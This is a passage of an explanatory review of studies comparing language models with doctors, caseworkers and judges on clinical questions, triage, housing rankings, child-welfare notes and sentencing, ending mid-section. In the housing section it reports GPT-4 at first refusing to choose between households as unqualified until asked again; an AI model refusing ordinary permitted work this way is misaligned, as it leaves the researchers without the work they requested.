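The questions need only basic medical knowledge. Kim and colleagues kept a question only if most of a panel of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. Five other physicians then took the test and averaged 66%. The best models, from around the start of 2025, did significantly worse: DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. The physicians had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, so they might have done better with more time.

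The gap closed within about a year. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) gave the same questions to newer models that reason at length before answering. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and it, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast were all statistically level with the physicians. GPT-5.1 identified the reading from the amputated limb as unreliable and based treatment on the patient's condition. On the 20 questions that most physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five.

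Some of the improvement may have come from memory, because the questions and answers were public.

### Altering existing questions

Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a simpler change in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, replacing the correct answer in multiple-choice exam questions with "none of the other answers". For example, if a question asked which vitamin a sailor with bleeding gums lacks, the new option would replace vitamin C and leave vitamins A, D and K. A model that can recognize scurvy should still answer correctly, but it can no longer do so by picking out the familiar phrase. The researchers altered 100 real exam questions this way and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was the only correct one, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

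Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* says that DeepSeek got a total of 6 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. These figures are probably only the extra errors that the change caused, because 26 out of 68 is 38%, which matches the largest fall in accuracy reported from the study. If so, accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek, 26 for ChatGPT and 38 for Llama. PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the DeepSeek model as R1, which reasons before it answers, and the Llama model as Llama 3.3 70B, which does not.

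The study compared each model with itself, not with doctors. People may also find "none of the other answers" harder, since they have to rule out every other option. Nothing about the patient changes, so the study is more a test of whether a model relies on familiar answers than of whether it can spot an exception.

Ethics puzzles give clearer examples of habit. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Many people fail to guess that the surgeon is his mother. In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer and colleagues removed the ambiguity by altering the riddle to state outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models of the time still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

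A larger test suggests that subtler changes still misled strong models in early 2026. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the findings that distinguish one disease from another, so the correct diagnosis changes.

| | First case right | Both cases right | Gave the old diagnosis again, after getting the first case right |
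|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

In more than a third of the errors that Chen and colleagues analysed for GPT-5, it ignored the decisive finding entirely.

### Habit or ambiguity

The MedEinst cases were hard even before anyone altered them, because Chen and colleagues chose patients whose two leading diagnoses were less than half a percentage point apart in probability. Some of that uncertainty may have carried over into the altered versions. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and judged the stated diagnoses appropriate in 96% of them. They did not diagnose the patients themselves, so nobody knows how many they would have got right.

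The researchers' screening of the cases suggests that the models did not simply lack the knowledge. Before including a pair, the researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 whether the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis, and at least two had to agree. So for every pair, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted a diagnosis that both often missed when they had to come up with it themselves. That fits the habit explanation, although a model may also agree too readily with a diagnosis someone else proposes.

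Some mARC-QA questions are also open to dispute. Infants with anencephaly rarely live more than a few days, and many have part of a brainstem, which can bleed. *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* includes a sample question in which an "asymptomatic" man reports severe pain after a nerve test on his prosthetic arm. A doctor who read this in a real file would suspect a mistake in the notes.

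Kim and colleagues looked for flawed questions among the 20 that most of the physicians missed. They reasoned that a model should answer an ambiguous question inconsistently. Over 15 attempts at each question, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine, consistently wrong on eight and inconsistent on only three. This check is weak, because a question with the wrong answer marked as correct would also produce consistent "errors". However, only three questions in the whole set were missed by at least four of the five physicians, so doctors as a group would probably reject few questions overall.

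The retest is better evidence because the questions and the marking stayed the same while the best score rose from 52% to 75%. Unless the newer models had memorised the answers, many of the earlier failures were avoidable. Ambiguity may explain some of the remaining failures, since the physicians disagreed with the marking a third of the time.

The two tests may give different results for newer models because a missing brain is hard to overlook once a model reasons through the case, whereas one changed symptom in a long history is easy to miss. The second case is much closer to ordinary medicine. Because mARC-QA contains only altered questions, a model that treated every question as a trick could do well on it and still give ordinary patients poor advice.

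### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

A test of a real product shows both kinds of mistake. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it handled triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They published the study in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their log, the product was running on GPT-5 mini, a small model.

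Clinicians wrote 30 medical scenarios for the main test, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added test results and measurements such as heart rate. Three physicians used published guidelines to rate the urgency of each of the 60 vignettes. Half had a single right answer, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring urgency levels.

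The researchers then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether the message included a remark that might sway the advice, and whether something made it hard for the patient to get care. This produced 960 answers. The table covers the vignettes with a single right answer.

| Right answer | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
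|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best on moderate cases and worst on the mildest and most severe. It sent mild cases to a doctor 95% of the time when it had only symptoms and history, but 34% of the time when it also had test results. In one of these cases, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of 32 answers said to see a doctor. Those 31 answers count as errors, though many doctors might think it sensible to have the bleeding checked.

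The figure for emergencies, which attracted the most attention, comes from two conditions. One was an asthma attack that had lasted 12 hours despite four uses of an inhaler. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting up to 48 hours in 28 of 32 answers. The version with test results included a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring and may soon stop breathing properly. This is close to a broken-leg case because the patient otherwise looked fairly stable and could still speak in full sentences. ChatGPT Health sometimes pointed out the raised level and then treated the patient's speech as reassuring.

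The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health told these patients to go to hospital in 27 of 32 answers, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't. All five misses were in the version with laboratory results, which included several reassuring numbers alongside the dangerous ones.

Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four emergencies with more obvious signs: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Across all six conditions, it underestimated the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

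Most of the details the researchers varied made little difference. The exception was the swaying remark, which raised the share of answers outside the usual level from 3% to 13% in vignettes where two levels were acceptable. It had no significant effect in vignettes where only one level was acceptable.

Responses to suicidal thoughts were more erratic. ChatGPT Health can display a banner directing people to crisis services. For one patient who had identified a method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. For another patient, it appeared more often with laboratory results than without. Laboratory results have little bearing on whether somebody at risk of suicide should be directed to crisis services, so this detail should not have changed the response.

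### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI welcomed research on the subject but objected that the test did not reflect normal use, according to Medical Economics. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that the company was still improving it before a wider release. The study's prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask for more information.

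The journal's reviewers raised similar concerns. One pointed out that only four of the vignettes were clear emergencies, and that 960 answers are not 960 separate tests when most of the variations have no effect. In the peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real people send. This is plausible, but people can also supply missing details during a real conversation.

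In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reran the 60 original vignettes on six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not ChatGPT Health itself. They varied whether the message kept its original wording or was reworded to sound more like a patient's, and whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer freely.

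| Message and form of answer | All vignettes: correct | Four emergency vignettes: not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The answers behind the 50% were mostly sensible, even though the figure looks like the original study's result. In every answer scored as a miss, the model recommended care within a day or two. For ketoacidosis without test results, it typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scoring recorded this as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". About 60% of all the free answers depended like this on something the patient still had to report or check.

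An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance. That claim came from a smaller set of scenarios, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in all 25 free-text answers but in none of the 25 where it had to choose a lettered option. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim when the original vignettes gave a different result.

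The retest helps to separate habit from ambiguity in the asthma case. With the original wording and a letter to choose, the newer models sent the patient with raised carbon dioxide to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16, which looks like a real weakness that stronger models have overcome. Without the test results, the newer models sent the patient there in only four of 12 runs, but the right answer is less certain in that version. A physician who checked the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The three physicians in the original study had agreed closely on urgency, but they were all members of the research team and worked from the same guidelines. No doctors took the test under the same conditions as the chatbot.

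*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that another product, a tool for physicians, made the opposite mistake and leaned towards caution. A cautious tool misses fewer emergencies, but it can also crowd waiting rooms with people who have minor illnesses such as sore throats.

### Unnecessary tests

Doctors also need to recognise when a patient does not need the usual test. Researchers from Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit tested six leading models on this in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They used hundreds of scenarios drawn from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against medical care that does patients little good.

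*AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that chatbots advised against unnecessary tests and treatments 94.6% of the time. They wrongly advised against necessary ones only 0.6% of the time, so they were not simply advising against everything. They did worse on two tests where medical guidance is disputed, recommending needless electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for low-risk patients in 28.3% of answers and needless ultrasound scans for small thyroid lumps found by chance in 42.8%. The rate of unnecessary test recommendations ranged from under 10% of answers for some chatbots to as high as 80% for others.

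Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, said that the models go wrong mainly in cases where doctors also hesitate. Both explanations for the altered questions could apply here. If experts disagree about whether a patient needs a scan, a model that recommends one may not be wrong. But doctors also order some tests out of habit, and a model trained on what doctors write could have learned the same habit. Comparing the models with practising doctors on the same scenarios would show whether following a model's advice would lead to more unnecessary tests or fewer.

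The researchers have not yet established what models do when a patient insists on a test. Real patients often do, and a doctor then has to judge whether refusing will protect the patient or just prompt them to seek the test elsewhere.

### Choosing a treatment

Doctors often give fluids to patients with acute kidney injury, but a large volume can be dangerous if the patient's heart is failing. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians see AI-assisted diagnosis, describes a language model that suggested a large infusion for a patient whose kidney injury had followed heart failure. The habit explanation predicts this kind of mistake, though a single example cannot show how common it is.

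Comparisons of models and doctors on treatment have reached different conclusions. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025) found that models had significant weaknesses in recommending treatment for Chinese general-practice cases, and that experienced doctors reasoned more coherently. The models it tested are now old. In August 2026, the physician Andrew Parsons still argued in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* that doctors are better at weighing treatment options. But the largest measured gap favours a model. In the *Science* study by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview scored far higher than physicians on five cases about what to do next.

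Five cases are too few to show whether doctors or models choose treatments better, and Brodeur and colleagues gave both the same written facts. Parsons may still be right about treatment in a clinic, where the doctor has to find out that the patient stopped taking a medicine or cannot get to the hospital three times a week. For written cases, though, little evidence supports a general claim that doctors choose treatments better than current models.

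A more informative experiment would use pairs of patients who differ in one fact, such as two people with kidney injury, only one of whom has heart failure. Doctors and models would choose a treatment for each patient without knowing which cases were the exceptions. Giving fluids to both patients would be the habitual error. Withholding fluids from both would also be wrong, but that error would not show up in a test made up only of exceptions.

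## Housing and child protection decisions by models and caseworkers

Later tests can often confirm a diagnosis, but no comparable test can show whether a caseworker with one vacant flat gave it to the right family. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank homeless households in St. Louis, Missouri, for housing. The rankings changed from run to run and had little relation to the city's official scores, so the researchers cautioned against replacing caseworkers with these models.

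### How St. Louis scores homeless households

US federal policy requires homelessness services to consider vulnerability when they allocate scarce housing. St. Louis used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire with versions for single adults, families and young people. It asks between 35 and 54 questions, such as where the person usually sleeps and whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless. Fixed rules turn the answers into a score, and a higher score should bring higher priority. The city has also used the Risk/Medical Frailty Score, which has 25 questions. Caseworkers (street-level bureaucrats, in Lipsky's term) can depart from both scores.

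More than 1,000 communities in North America have used the VI-SPDAT. Critics argue that it disadvantages some groups and oversimplifies people's needs, and it has since fallen out of favour.

The most vulnerable household is not always the one that housing would help most. Suppose household A has an 80% chance of becoming homeless again after a stay in an emergency shelter, and a 70% chance after transitional housing, which lasts longer and includes support. For household B, the chances are 50% and 20%. A is more vulnerable, but transitional housing lowers B's risk by 30 percentage points and A's by only 10. A rule that puts the most vulnerable first would give A the place in transitional housing, even though giving it to B would be more likely to prevent a return to homelessness.

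### Ten pairs of households

The first experiment reused ten pairs of households from a 2022 study by Amanda Kube and colleagues, in which 458 people recruited online acted as caseworkers. A table listed each household's size, income, disabilities and requests for help. One household in each pair would get transitional housing and the other a place in a shelter. Some participants also saw an estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again within two years.

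Pokharel and colleagues gave the same pairs to eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all now outdated. Each model judged each pair ten times under each of four conditions. When the models saw only the risk estimates, seven consistently favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 favoured the higher-risk one. When they saw only the household data, they favoured the lower-risk household in some pairs and the higher-risk one in others.

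The researchers call this second pattern inconsistent, but the models generally gave the same answer each time they saw the same pair. A model could reasonably favour a high-risk family with small children in one pair and a low-risk person with a disability in another.

People had similarly made mixed choices until they saw the risk estimates. The resemblance is loose, though, and these people had no casework experience. The households were not chosen for being unusual either, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare cases. GPT-4 at first responded that it was not qualified to choose, and the researchers repeated the request until it made a choice.

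### Ranking real households

The second experiment used the questionnaire answers of 1,584 real households from 2021 to 2024. To keep this information confidential, the researchers ran two small open models on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. They built each ranking in three steps:

1. Pick about 40% of all possible pairs of households at random.
2. Show the model both households' answers for each of these pairs and ask which one should get transitional housing.
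3. Combine the choices into a ranking with a method called Rank Centrality, which gives a household more credit for beating one that itself beats many others.

The method assumes that each household has a strength θ, and that household i beats household j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). A household with a strength of 3 would beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four.

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model. In the table below, a correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

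| Rank correlation | 325 single adults | 698 families | 561 young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, first run with second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first run with second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama with VI-SPDAT (two runs) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek with VI-SPDAT (two runs) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Correlations with the medical frailty score were also close to zero, ranging from −0.03 to 0.16.

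The low agreement between runs is the most damaging result. Each household appeared in well over 100 comparisons on average, so chance differences in which pairs were compared should mostly have averaged out. The models' choices must therefore have been close to arbitrary. One possible cause is that language models often favour whichever option they read first. The answers that seemed to influence the rankings most also changed between runs, and a household's position was sometimes affected by questions it had left unanswered.

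Larger models might be more stable, as they were on the ten pairs, although those pairs were much simpler than a full questionnaire.

Pokharel and colleagues also describe different models as inconsistent with one another. They did not directly correlate Llama's rankings with DeepSeek's, but Llama's rankings had a slight negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT, while DeepSeek's had a slight positive one.

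The poor match with the official scores is harder to interpret. Llama's rankings barely agreed with each other when the task was repeated, so they could not agree closely with the official scores. The instructions also mentioned household need but did not include the scoring rules or say that the most vulnerable must come first. Llama may have favoured households that seemed likely to do well, as most of the larger models did when given risk estimates. That would conflict with federal policy, but it would not show that the model had misread the answers.

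### How well the scores predict caseworkers' choices

The researchers then checked which rankings best predicted who received intensive help, meaning transitional housing, permanent supportive housing or quick help with moving into a rented home. They scored each ranking by the chance that it placed a randomly chosen household that got this help above a randomly chosen one that did not. Random ordering would score 0.50.

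| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Medical frailty score | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama (two runs) | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek (two runs) | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

For families and young people, the official scores were hardly better than the models. The VI-SPDAT did best for single adults, but only 68 of them received intensive help, and its lead over Llama could be due to chance.

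All 18 figures are also above 0.50, which is odd because a ranking unrelated to the allocations should fall below 0.50 about half the time. Some statistical software reverses a ranking by default if that makes it more predictive. If that happened here, Llama's 0.62 might mean that it ranked the people who got housing near the bottom, which would fit its negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT.

As with the Berkeley advisers, disagreement with caseworkers does not prove that a model was wrong. Pokharel and colleagues point out that who gets housing depends heavily on what is available that week. Caseworkers' decisions and a model's output may also serve different goals. Likewise, caseworkers in St. Louis often departed from the official scores, but that alone does not show that the scores were poor.

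### What caseworkers did with their discretion

An earlier study gives some reason to trust the caseworkers. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) fitted decision trees to records from 2007 to 2014, before St. Louis had a formula for setting priorities. The trees were at most four questions deep, much like those that reproduced bail decisions in Harris County. One tree assigned transitional housing to households headed by a man who earned no more than about $667 a month and either had called the hotline before or was under 23.

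These simple rules matched 9,481 of 12,546 decisions. The researchers treated the other 3,065, about a quarter, as uses of discretion. In 688 of them, the rules pointed to a shelter but the caseworker gave transitional housing, and in 749 the reverse happened.

Both groups were less vulnerable than other households for whom the rules had made the same recommendation. To estimate what each household stood to gain, the researchers used

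gain = P(return to homelessness | shelter) − P(return to homelessness | transitional housing)

The 688 households moved up to transitional housing had a larger average estimated gain than any of 1,000 random groups of the same size. The 749 moved down to a shelter had about the same estimated loss as a random group would have. So caseworkers, who had no access to these estimates, seem to have given extra help to people who would benefit from it without taking it from those who needed it most.

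However, the gains are a statistical model's predictions, not observed outcomes. The model used only recorded facts, so its estimates could not reflect any benefit from a caseworker noticing something missing from the record. A more complex program using the same 34 facts about each household predicted caseworkers' choices much better than the short trees did. Caseworkers therefore seem to have used much of this discretion to respond to unusual combinations of recorded facts, which a computer could in principle learn to do. The ExpertTest that researchers adapted for college advisers instead tests for knowledge from outside the data.

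Some departures from the rules may have had little to do with the household. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, found that caseworkers were less likely to move someone down to a shelter when more people had left transitional housing in the previous week. After a typical busier week, with about four extra exits, the odds of such a move were 19% lower. Caseworkers also departed from the rules more often on Mondays, perhaps because of staffing or because harder cases had waited over the weekend.

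The same paper treats exceptions as limited in number. Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and can make only one more exception. She should make it now only if the gain is larger than the gain she can expect from waiting. If half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer 10 points, waiting is worth 5 points on average, so she should use the exception on the first case that offers 10. If instead half of cases offer nothing, 45% offer 4 points and 5% offer 60, waiting is worth 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 60 = 4.8 points on average, so she should not use it on a first case that offers 4. When a few cases matter far more than the rest, a good decision-maker saves exceptions for them and will seem to follow the rules most of the time.

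### What outcome data would settle the question

Researchers can't tell whether a model or a caseworker chooses better without knowing what happened to the households afterwards. They would record whether each household was homeless again within two years, and preferably also illness, deaths and children taken into care. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether the aim is to protect the most vulnerable or to prevent the most homelessness, because the best choice may depend on the aim.

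As with bail, ordinary records do not show what would have happened under the other decision. Researchers would solve this problem by choosing at random whether to follow the caseworker or the model whenever the two picked different households for an available place, and then tracking both households. Only 287 of the 1,584 households in *Street-Level AI* received intensive help, so one city might need years to collect enough of these random draws.

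*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes similar problems at a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Their software predicts whether a child will end up in foster care, but some children in danger can be kept safe at home with the right help. The researchers found cases that staff treated as high-risk but the software did not. They propose training an algorithm on staff decisions where staff agree consistently, and on recorded outcomes elsewhere. They warn that experts can agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, so agreement among caseworkers does not guarantee good outcomes.

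Conventional prediction models have at least been tested against outcome data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes models that predict which tenants facing eviction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, will need homelessness services within a year. The models identified 28% of the people who became homeless and whom the county's existing process had overlooked. But they covered everyone facing eviction, including people who had never asked the county for help, so this figure may reflect who applies more than how well staff judge applicants. The models also predict who will need help, and, as with households A and B, those people may not be the ones who would benefit most from it.

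### Later tests on housing records

A search found no study that repeats the St. Louis ranking with a leading model. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, comes closest. It used the same records but again only small models (Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen2.5 7B). Researchers avoid commercial services because the records are confidential, but a university with more computing power could run much larger open models itself.

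The follow-up separates two kinds of consistency. A model can contradict itself within a single run by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It can also produce different rankings on different runs. For a large group, the first kind is approximately

ζ = 1 − 4r

where r is the share of all sets of three households that form such a circle. Random choices produce a circle a quarter of the time, so they score 0, and a model that never contradicts itself scores 1.

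Llama's judgements were the least contradictory in all three groups of households and in a set of emergency patients. Qwen's rankings were the most stable in all four groups, but its judgements were usually the most contradictory. Collecting more comparisons made the rankings more stable without reducing the contradictions. An agency that tested only one kind of consistency could therefore choose a model that does badly on the other, and a model that passed both tests could still be consistently unfair.

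Training models on local cases may help more than finding a better way to combine answers. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) followed 471 homeless clients of a charity that does street outreach. Llama models predicted the best housing each client would reach by 2021, ranging from staying on the street to a permanent home.

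| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no extra training | 23% |
| Llama 70B, no extra training, with summaries of case notes | 31% |
| Llama 17B, no extra training | 33% |
| Llama 17B, no extra training, with summaries of case notes | 47% |
| Random forest (a conventional statistical method) | 61% |
| Llama 70B, trained on local cases | 70% |
| Llama 70B, trained on local cases, with summaries | 69% |

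The researchers set aside 15% of the clients for testing, or about 70 people, so the trained model's lead over the random forest could be due to chance. Its lead over the untrained models is far too large for that. The untrained 17B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 62% when the researchers told it that the most predictive fact was the best housing the person had previously had. Apparently the model could already read the records but didn't know which facts mattered in that city.

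These results weaken the case that language models in general cannot handle housing records, but they concern prediction rather than judgement. Where someone ended up living depended partly on what staff and landlords had decided, so a model could score well by reproducing their mistakes. The study also does not report results separately for unusual clients.

### Reading child-welfare case notes

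Case notes might supply some missing facts, because caseworkers write down things that have no box on a form. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-protection agency that wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. They had 52,748 notes about 720 families from 2022 to 2025.

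Each family normally has a service plan with activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each of about 6,000 notes on 100 families showed work or progress on an activity in the family's plan. One researcher read the same notes and consulted two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant |
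|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The model did reasonably well on short cases, which tended to follow the plan. It could also label notes by theme, such as custody or mental health, although the researchers only spot-checked these labels. Together, the labels and the human judgements showed that new health and legal problems came to dominate the longest cases while the original plan became outdated. A supervisor could use this overview to find families whose plans need rewriting.

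The model missed 13% to 15% of relevant notes, whatever the length of the case. For example, one plan included psychiatric care, but the model did not link a hospital's initials or the term "Form 1" to that care. It also counted irrelevant notes as relevant, treating almost any mention of support as progress towards a stronger "support system", a phrase with a narrower meaning in social work.

Under one family's plan, the agency would get the separated parents to work with a mediator. No mediator appeared in the notes, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between the parents to arrange visits. Even the people from the agency were unsure whether this counted as progress. Managers might say no, because mediation is not a caseworker's job, while a caseworker might say yes, because such help builds trust. This is a case of exceptions and gaps, and a longer record would not settle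 it.

Moon and colleagues conclude that language models cannot replace caseworkers' judgement. Their examples support this for the model they tested, but many of its errors had simpler causes. The researchers had removed names to protect families, so the model often could not identify which parent a note was about. They also gave it one note at a time, while the human reader read all of a family's notes and could remember earlier events. Providing a glossary and the full case history might remove many of these errors, especially with a stronger model. As in the Berkeley study, the model's score is hard to judge without knowing how often two experts would agree.

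The study did not test the model on decisions about children, and reading notes accurately is only the first step towards deciding whether a child is safe at home.

### Whether models notice the effects of earlier decisions

Agencies may also use language models to build the risk scores that guide their staff. A common problem in this work is that the recorded outcomes partly reflect what staff did. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests whether models can avoid this problem.

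Suppose a hotline receives calls about 100 children with similar records. Without help, 60% of them would be the subject of another call within six months, and with help only 10% would be. Staff investigate 90 of the calls and arrange help for those children, but take no action on the other ten. The records will then show about 15 repeat calls, nine about children who got help and six about children who didn't. A program trained on all 100 records will estimate the risk at 15% and may recommend ignoring similar calls in future, even though the risk looks low only because staff helped most of these children.

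One remedy is to train the program only on records of children whose calls staff did not investigate. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models a description of invented hotline records and asked them to write code that would predict repeat calls and inform future decisions. They counted an answer as correct if the code used this remedy or an equivalent one.

| Request | Six models tested in August 2026 | Five newer models tested in September 2026 |
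|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0% | 23% |
| Plain explanation of how decisions may affect outcomes | 51% | 100% |
| Full technical instructions | 99% | 100% |

The August group included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the trap without a hint in 24 of 30 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in seven. The other three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, avoided it in a combined three of 90 attempts.

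In 57% of the newer models' answers without a hint, the explanation mentioned that staff decisions affect outcomes, but the code ignored this. Most of these answers included a warning that the predictions did not show what would happen without an investigation. The request had asked for a prediction of repeat calls, so providing one with a clear warning is a fairly mild failure. It becomes dangerous if an analyst runs the code without reading the warning.

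The test did not include rare cases as such, but the same problem can hide them. If staff recognise an unusual danger and deal with it, the family's record will show a good outcome, and a program may learn to rate similar families as safe.

The standard remedy also has a weakness that matters for discretion. It relies on the assumption that

P(repeat call if ignored | record) = P(repeat call | record, staff ignored the call)

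This holds only if staff had no relevant information beyond the record. For example, a hotline worker might take no action because the caller mentions that the children have already moved in with their grandmother, and nobody enters this in the database. The children in ignored calls will then be safer than their records suggest, and a program trained on those calls will underestimate the danger to a child with the same record who is still at home. When Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on ignored calls, the newer models named at least one assumption behind the method in 36% of their child-welfare answers, and the older ones did so in 4%.

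## Legal judgement, exceptions and minority outcomes

Courts deal with exceptions and gaps in the law more openly than most institutions. When no settled rule covers a dispute, or an exception to a rule seems justified, the judge still has to decide and often has to publish reasons. Researchers can compare a model's answer with the official one in a published decision, although another judge might have decided the same case differently.

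### Two ways to get an exception wrong

A judge can refuse an exception that the law allows, or make one that has no basis in law. Ordinary accuracy scores count both as errors without distinguishing them. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates the two.

They used 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, all with publicly released recordings or footage. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments:

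- The court's judgment: what the court actually decided.
- A rigid judgment: it applies the statute to the facts and ignores the circumstances.
- An ungrounded judgment: it responds to the story of the case but relies on legal grounds that have no support.

The model receives the evidence, some background, the statutes that might apply and a few comparable precedents. It has to work out the charge for itself, then give a disposition (the type of outcome, such as prison or a suspended sentence), the length of the sentence and its reasons. A formula measures how far its decision is from each of the three judgments:

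distance = λd × (1 if the dispositions differ, otherwise 0) + λs × |ln(1 + s) − ln(1 + s′)| / ln(1 + smax)

Here s and s′ are the lengths of the two sentences, smax is the longest sentence in the data, and λd and λs set how much each part counts. The model's decision belongs to the closest judgment.

In an invented case, a woman who has lost her job steals baby formula, her third theft. The statute sets 12 months in prison for a third theft but lets the court reduce and suspend the sentence in exceptional circumstances. A model's output reduces the sentence to nine months but does not suspend it. If both parts of the distance formula count equally and the longest sentence in the data is 300 months, the distances are as follows.

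| Judgment | Decision | Distance from the model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Court's | 6 months, suspended | 0.53 |
| Rigid | 12 months in prison | 0.02 |
| Ungrounded | Acquittal because she needed the formula, which is no defence under this law | 0.70 |

The model's decision counts as rigid because it slightly reduced the sentence but did not use the power to suspend it. If it had suspended a 12-month sentence, its decision would have counted as matching the court's, even though the sentence would have been twice as long.

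The formula doesn't include the charge or the reasons, so a model can name the wrong offence, or give poor reasons, and still match the court. Similarly, an "ungrounded" result means only that the outcome resembled the ungrounded judgment, and the model's argument may have been different.

### How the models scored

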